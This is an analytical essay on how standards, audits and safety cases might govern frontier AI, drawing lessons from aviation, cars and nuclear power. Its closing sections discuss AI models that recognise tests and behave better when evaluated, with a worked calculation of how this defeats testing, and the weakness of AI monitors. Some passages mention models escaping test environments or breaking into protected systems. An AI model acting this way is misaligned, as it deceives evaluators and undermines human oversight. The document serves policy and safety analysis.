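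A formal standard could require developers to test each new model for dangerous knowledge of biology and have an independent reviewer check the results. A government institute could specify the questions and the pass mark, and replace them when more capable models made them obsolete. The committee behind DO-178C similarly kept the core document stable and put new techniques in supplements.

In one of two alternatives Roberts and Ziosi considered, newer organisations could replace the formal bodies altogether, as they did for the internet, where ISO tried to write standards and largely failed. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together. An AI company can sell its model without any common safety standard, so it has less reason to help write a good one unless someone puts pressure on it. Formal bodies already have government links and certification systems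 that can provide some of this pressure.

The formal bodies could also make more use of their faster procedures, including the Publicly Available Specification that ISO used for SOTIF. Roberts and Ziosi think that these procedures are still too slow for AI, and that their lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to get the rules they want.

OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that independent assessors can apply to models, computing infrastructure and applications. This could make the assessors' results easier to compare. But the companies being assessed would help write the criteria, which creates a risk that they will shape them in their own favor.

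### Objections to the division

Roberts and Ziosi argue against replacing formal standards bodies, partly because AI companies have little incentive to write strong safety standards. Companies have the same weak incentive when they write leading-edge specifications through their own consortia. Government institutes are more independent, but they often rely on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

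The division also gives the most dangerous problems to the institutions with the least formal authority. Almost every developer could accept a standard that required it to test for dangerous capabilities. The specification would cover the difficult questions of which test to use and which result should stop a release. If several bodies published specifications, a developer could choose the most lenient one and still claim to meet the standard. Roberts and Ziosi recognise this risk, which they call forum shopping, and hope that partnerships between the institutions will reduce it. But they found that the links between standards bodies and government AI institutes looked weak.

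Settled issues can also reopen. Researchers had well-established ways to reduce bias in programs that sort job applicants, but many of these did not carry over to language models. Someone would have to decide when an issue was ready for a formal standard, and when a new kind of model meant that it no longer was.

It is also unclear how far the study applies to other dangers. Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that fairness is not representative. Countries disagree about fairness partly because their laws and values differ, but nearly all would agree that a model should not help a terrorist build a biological weapon. They might still struggle to agree on a test, because its questions would have to stay secret.

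The proposal still seems better than asking a slow committee to specify tests that will be out of date by the time it finishes. But the comparison with DO-178C suggests that frontier AI would also need someone with authority over the specifications, much as aviation regulators decide whether a supplement is good enough to use.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea.

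*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. If so, it would do more to standardize methods than anything else in the table. Its founders have not explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

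The government would not oversee the new authority, which is a large departure from the FINRA model. FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI company could refuse to join the new authority, or leave when a rule became expensive.

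The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The result is a regulator that answers to the companies it regulates.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to letting the largest companies write them. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with those companies, but the worry is reasonable. Hassabis expects large-scale testing to need substantial money, mostly from industry. Google could easily afford a test that a smaller company could not, and the companies that paid for the authority would probably have the most say over which tests it required.

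Bill Gates argued in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control, because a president could use such a regulator for political ends. This is a reason to keep the authority away from the White House, but not to leave it with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

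The authority could still be useful without legal powers. If it published a good test for dangerous biological knowledge, outsiders could ask any developer for its results. Lawyers could also cite the test against companies that had never joined.

### Promises at the White House and in Paris

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The commitment is described as "morally binding", an acknowledgement that nobody can enforce it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the plan also provides for oversight by company boards and leaves room for a later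 federal law.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the commitment as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One of them is what the auditors should measure companies against. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls but needs an agreed standard to judge whether those controls are good enough. The planned Standards Authority might supply one, but three of the six signers would then have written the rules for their own audits.

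The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, is vaguer. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Under that wording, a company could run no outside tests and argue that none had been appropriate. The signatories agreed on no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

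### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI published a series of its own proposals in the same months. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's head of global affairs, called for binding national safety requirements, with voluntary industry standards as an immediate step. Lehane wanted the standards to begin with monitoring. Developers would have to watch for models that pursue a task in ways people did not intend, and show that their safeguards against this behavior are effective. Lehane set this as a goal but did not specify how developers would show it.

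Lehane also proposed requiring developers to notify an organisation promptly in writing if a model under development breaks into its protected systems. SB 53 may not cover this kind of incident.

On 21 September, OpenAI recommended that government AI institutes help set international standards, coordinated through the American institute, and that countries agree on how to classify and report incidents (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*). A shared classification is a modest aim, but without one, a company might record an escape from a test environment as a security breach while another records it as a failed experiment, and nobody could tell whether such escapes were becoming more common.

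A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that developers did not expect. The proposal would at least make developers argue for safety while they can still change the model, which is what Feakins and colleagues wanted. OpenAI plans to codify its guidelines, but so far it would both write them and judge whether it had followed them.

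OpenAI made the most ambitious proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how far AI may exceed people's abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary its publisher wrote with AI help, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. A shared rule would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

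OpenAI has proposed that the first check measure how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the threshold should be or what a developer must do to pass. Two days after the proposal, UK AISI reported that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. This makes the check more urgent, but it also means a developer could soon have no model that passes, and would then have a strong interest in an easier test.

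### Why even a simple measure needs a standard

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model splits a passage into $N$ pieces, each a word or part of a word, and gives the whole passage a probability $P$, its perplexity is

$$e^{-\frac{1}{N}\ln P}.$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. A lower perplexity is better.

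Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, so that $\ln P$ is $-2{,}400$ for both (the figures are invented). The first model splits the passage into 1,200 pieces and the second into 1,500. Their perplexities are

$$e^{2400/1200} \approx 7.4 \quad\text{and}\quad e^{2400/1500} \approx 5.0.$$

The second model looks much more capable, although the only difference is how it divides the text. If the threshold were 6, the second company would have to stop and prove its safeguards while the first carried on. The companies could avoid this by measuring the average per letter instead of per piece. They would also have to agree on the passage and keep it out of the training data, since a model that has memorised a text predicts it very well.

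Writing a specification for perplexity is not difficult, and a small technical group could probably do it in weeks. This is the kind of detailed work that Roberts and Ziosi want to give to faster institutions. But the specification would only make the companies' measurements comparable, and could not establish what level is dangerous.

### Best practice before formal standards

In July 2026 a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, including Britain and the United States, completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers testing methods, and no developer has to follow it.

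On 12 October, UK AISI set out a wider plan in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It argued that AI had outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It offered to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it did not want to impose requirements.

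This is close to what Roberts and Ziosi recommend, which is for a technically skilled institute to go first and a formal committee to follow once people agree. It also suits an institute that needs developers to keep giving it access to their unreleased models. But developers can ignore the advice until someone gives it more force. If a committee began turning it into an ISO standard now and took the usual 18 to 36 months, the standard would be published between June 2028 and December 2029.

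## When a standard comes too early and when it comes too late

An ISO standard for frontier AI published in 2029 would come too late for the models people are using in 2026. It might also come too early if nobody knew by then which tests and safeguards worked. Aircraft and car makers faced the same difficulty, and their experience partly supports both concerns.

### Arguments for holding back

A committee that writes a standard before it has good evidence may require a method that doesn't work. Interim Defence Standard 00-55 required proofs before there was good evidence for them, but they turned out to find errors efficiently. A subtler danger is that a sound requirement can hold back a better method. DO-178B's rules on testing held back proofs for 19 years.

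Early standards also tend to cover only the hazards their writers already know. ISO 26262, published in 2011, dealt only with faults, and the SOTIF specification, which covers hazards that occur without a fault, followed seven years later. This supports the complaint about scope, but it doesn't show that ISO should have waited. Carmakers already had many faults to deal with, and waiting would have left them without a standard for those too.

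Critics also worry that companies will treat compliance as if it were safety. The software in the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed met its requirements. But aviation had been using the software standard DO-178B or its successor for about 25 years by then, so waiting to set a standard does not seem to prevent this problem.

Waiting also does little to stop companies from shaping a standard to suit themselves. This did happen with UL 4600, where companies on the panel got a text that lets them employ their own assessors. But companies usually have more money and influence once a technology has succeeded. If governments wait, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may write the rules through their planned Standards Authority.

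So only the worries about methods and scope are arguments about timing. Critics of early standards could also put more emphasis on the risk of losing a useful technology. Rushby mentions a software-dependent warning system that has largely stopped disoriented pilots from flying sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes used to cause half of all aviation deaths. If regulators in 1982 had insisted on a failure rate for software, which nobody could supply, airlines might never have installed the system.

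### What waiting costs

If a standard comes too late, people may get hurt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many industries accepted strict outside oversight only after a disaster. In the United States, a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, before the law required companies to get approval for new drugs. Regulators greatly tightened aviation standards after accidents such as the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon. As a counterexample, the paper cites the 1926 American law that introduced some aviation certification. Industry leaders supported it because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

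A published standard does not prevent harm if companies can ignore it, as Uber could ignore SAE's guidelines for test operators in Arizona.

Companies' safety claims are also hard to compare without a standard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites METR's finding that AI companies' safety policies vary substantially and share no threshold for a dangerous capability. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford lists documents from seven companies and notes that no two have the same name.

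A shared measure helps only if a better score means a safer system. For example, California had every company testing driverless cars report how often a human took over, but these counts made cautious companies look worse.

The last argument against waiting is that company habits become the standard by default. This happened with E-Gas, the German carmakers' method of monitoring engine computers, and the result was not bad because the method was fairly good. But its users were trying to solve a shared engineering problem, whereas AI companies are also deciding how much safety work to do before they release a model. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, when one company weakens its safety standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

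AI companies' practices are already starting to shape standards. The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers fund, lists identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards among its core tasks. In *Safety frameworks and standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compare companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and look for ways each could strengthen the other. The comparison is sensible because the companies have most of the practical experience. It also means a committee starting in 2028 would probably begin with whatever the companies were doing by then.

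### The Nimrod safety case

A company can write a safety case before any standard exists and change it as the technology changes, which may help with the problem of timing. But the safety case itself can be badly flawed, as it was for the Nimrod aircraft.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach. The danger dated from design changes that began in the 1960s.

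The Nimrod aircraft had a recent safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the official review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the review, published in 2009, called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

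Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review, said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that 40% of the risks had not been closed off or properly reduced, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials still accepted the safety case as complete during a PowerPoint presentation. The engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft every day had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

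The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system that has survived 30 years only an even chance of surviving another 30, if the observer has no other information. Most of the other information about the Nimrod was bad. The aircraft were getting old and had a history of fuel leaks, and the air force was flying them harder than before.

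Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Authors wrote them to satisfy a rule, auditors checked the process instead of the substance, and the arguments tended to reach the conclusion the customer wanted. A British inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999 had already heard that railway companies' safety cases were bureaucratic and that outside consultants wrote too many of them. Critics make much the same complaints about standards, so a flexible argument can turn into a routine exercise just as a fixed list of requirements can.

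Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them, but making them shorter, writing them in plainer language and renaming them "risk cases". He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe. McDermid and Kelly warned against reconstructing, years later, the safety case that engineers should have written while designing the system. AI developers who begin a safety case after training a model risk making a similar mistake.

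His advice to write safety cases in-house seems to conflict with the calls for outsiders to judge AI companies. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case knew too little about how the air force used the aircraft, whereas an AI company's own staff know their model well but have a reason to approve it. To address both problems, the people who know the system should write the argument, and someone else with the power to refuse it should judge it. The British government did something like this after the review by creating an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Defence Equipment & Support, the government's procurement organisation, counts the regulator's creation among the review's most significant results.

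One disaster can't show whether safety cases work better or worse than standards. Nobody has counted the accidents that each has prevented.

### Ways to keep a standard revisable

If a fixed standard and a flexible argument can both fail, it makes sense to look for standards that committees can easily correct. The earlier industries tried several ways to make correction easier.

| Device | Example | Main weakness |
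|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The SOTIF specification | The date may arrive before a replacement is ready |
| Alternative means of compliance | DO-178 and its successors | The developer must show that an unfamiliar method is as good |
| Goal-based wording | The British standard 00-56 | Developers may not know how to meet the goal |
| Frequent revision | UL 4600 | The panel may not hear what went wrong |
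| A recorded purpose for each objective | Rushby's proposal | The committee may not agree on the purpose |

Expiry dates and frequent revision force a committee to look at a standard again, but they don't tell the committee what to change. An alternative means of compliance is more useful to a developer with a better idea, who can use it without waiting for a new edition. It helps small companies least, because they can rarely afford to persuade a regulator to accept an alternative. Goal-based wording avoids that negotiation by not prescribing a method, but British defence contractors responded to it by going back to the old prescriptive standard.

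Rushby's proposal would take little effort and would make the other devices work better. Suppose a standard for AI required someone to read a sample of each model's written reasoning. If the standard stated that its purpose was to catch a model planning something harmful, everyone could see that the rule would become useless once models could make such plans without writing them down. A developer could also propose another way to catch such planning, and a regulator would know how to judge it. Without the stated purpose, a company could keep reading samples for years after this happened and truthfully report that it complied.

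Rushby would go further and have each standard include a full argument that the evidence it requires establishes stated safety goals. That is probably too much to ask of a committee in a new field. The DO-178C committee knew its subject far better than anyone knows frontier AI, and still could not agree why its objectives were necessary. But a committee could at least record competing reasons for a rule, or admit that the rule was a guess. Future committees would then know which rules to test first.

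### When voluntary schemes worked

Most of the current rules for frontier AI are voluntary, so it matters whether voluntary schemes have ever made a dangerous industry safer. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines aviation and nuclear power, using incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. Simpson and colleagues found that groups of companies had been key to improving safety in both industries, and concluded that such groups could do something similar for frontier AI without burdening companies too much. They drew four lessons from each industry and made seven recommendations, two of them for national regulators, which suggests they did not expect companies to manage entirely alone.

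Aviation's voluntary schemes depended on protecting the people who supplied information. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially and without fear of retribution since 1976. Airlines also share data from ordinary flights, with identifying details removed. The Flight Safety Foundation says the FAA, airlines and pilots' unions spent about ten years working out legal protections before the FAA issued its guidance on such programmes in April 2004. AI companies that expect to start sharing reports of dangerous incidents within a few months may be underestimating the work.

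Financial incentives mattered more in nuclear power. Reddy, writing about insurance and AI liability, explains that the US Price-Anderson Act requires every licensed operator to contribute if a major accident at any plant costs more than private insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The industry's own regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), could build on that shared interest.

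AI companies have much less of a shared interest in one another's safety than the nuclear utilities in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A disaster caused by one company's model might turn the public against all of them, but the others would not have to pay for it. AI companies also compete for the same customers, whereas most American electric utilities in INPO's early years had their own territories. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning of an equivalent to INPO, but one with "a very long way to go".

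*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes to create the missing interest through an insurer that the AI companies would own together. The insurer would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. The idea fits the nuclear industry's experience well, but a careless company might stay out unless a law required it to join.

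Research on other industries also suggests that voluntary schemes are not enough on their own. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as chemicals and health care. It concluded that an effective system needs a capable body to lead it, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance.

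| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for sales to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments about protecting AI systems from theft and misuse, not measurements of safety. Mitch and colleagues also argue, in favour of the industry body, that companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them. But the ratings are consistent with what happened to the voluntary guidelines in Arizona, and the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the White House commitment will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

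### How fast the models change

The most obvious limit of the comparison with aviation is that AI models change much faster than aircraft. The gaps between editions of DO-178 were about 3, 8 and 19 years. Rushby thinks this slow process could keep up because new generations of aircraft came only every 10 or 20 years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, then new versions in August, November and February, about one every three months. At that pace, 6 to 12 new models would come out in the 18 to 36 months a committee took to write a standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls an audit before release "a moving target" for this reason.

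A standard doesn't have to change whenever the product does. Methods of writing software changed much faster than aircraft did, but DO-178B remained useful because many of its objectives did not depend on a particular method. Roberts and Ziosi's division between slow and fast institutions relies on the same idea. But the tests used to decide whether a developer may release a model would still go out of date quickly.

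### The missing accident record

Aviation learned from a terrible record of accidents. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, reports that about 185,000 people have died in civilian aviation accidents, and the NTSB has investigated more than 153,000 accidents since 1967. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from, and nobody should want them to have one.

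But DO-178 also had to set out how to check programs before there was any record of a faulty one destroying an airliner, although it could rely on aviation's investigators and long experience of other failures. The missing record is therefore more a reason for modest rules than for no rules.

AI companies could also learn from near misses, as pilots do. The Frontier Model Forum admits that the field is still in the early stages of working out how to share information about them. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as a near miss, which is easier when two aircraft nearly collide than when a model gives someone slightly too much help with a weapon.

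Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests another substitute. The American government has required insurers for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. This would give legislators an idea of how much a disaster might cost, which would help them decide how much to spend on preventing one. They would learn much less about how likely the disaster is or which safeguards would stop it.

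### Who checks and what they measure

Aircraft makers face more independent checking than AI companies, which mostly judge themselves, but the difference is smaller than it looks. In the United States, FAA-approved engineers who work for the manufacturers do much of the checking under DO-178B. Rushby thinks there is a fair argument for this arrangement, since these engineers know their systems better than outsiders would and there are more of them. Independent review can also fail, as it did with the Nimrod, which had an independent adviser but still had a worthless safety case.

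AI doesn't necessarily need many government inspectors. The bigger difference between aviation and AI is that the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, whoever checked it, while an AI company can usually release a model even if the auditor it hired writes a critical report.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* notes that developers often test for dangerous abilities they hope not to find, which is different from verifying that a model is safe or reliable. But aviation's measures look settled partly because they are old. The FAA required catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" in 1970 and took 12 years to publish a number defining that phrase. Regulators can begin with a rough requirement, as long as somebody has the authority to interpret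 it.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

The hardest difference to answer is that an AI model, unlike an aircraft's flap, may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use.

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model misbehaves on fewer than one task in 1,000. By the zero-failure rule, it needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Now suppose that the model really misbehaves on one task in 100, ten times the limit, but recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in all of those. Its chance of passing every test is about

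$$e^{-3{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01} = e^{-0.3} \approx 74\%.$$

If the model could not recognise tests, it would almost certainly fail them. The developer would need about 100 times as many tests of the same kind to get the confidence it thought it had.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI developers could likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, or build tests from real tasks so that the model has more trouble telling tests from real use. These methods work well for misbehaviour that happens often enough to show up in a sample, but poorly for a single catastrophic act, which might first appear outside the tests.

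Rushby describes a safeguard for aircraft that reduces reliance on testing the main system. A separate program watches for violations of a safety requirement, and when it detects one, other systems ignore the main program's output. This monitor is much simpler than the main program, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly. AI developers already use monitors, but they have not found a simple rule that separates harmful answers from helpful ones, so the monitor is often another AI model that is hard to verify for the same reasons as the first.
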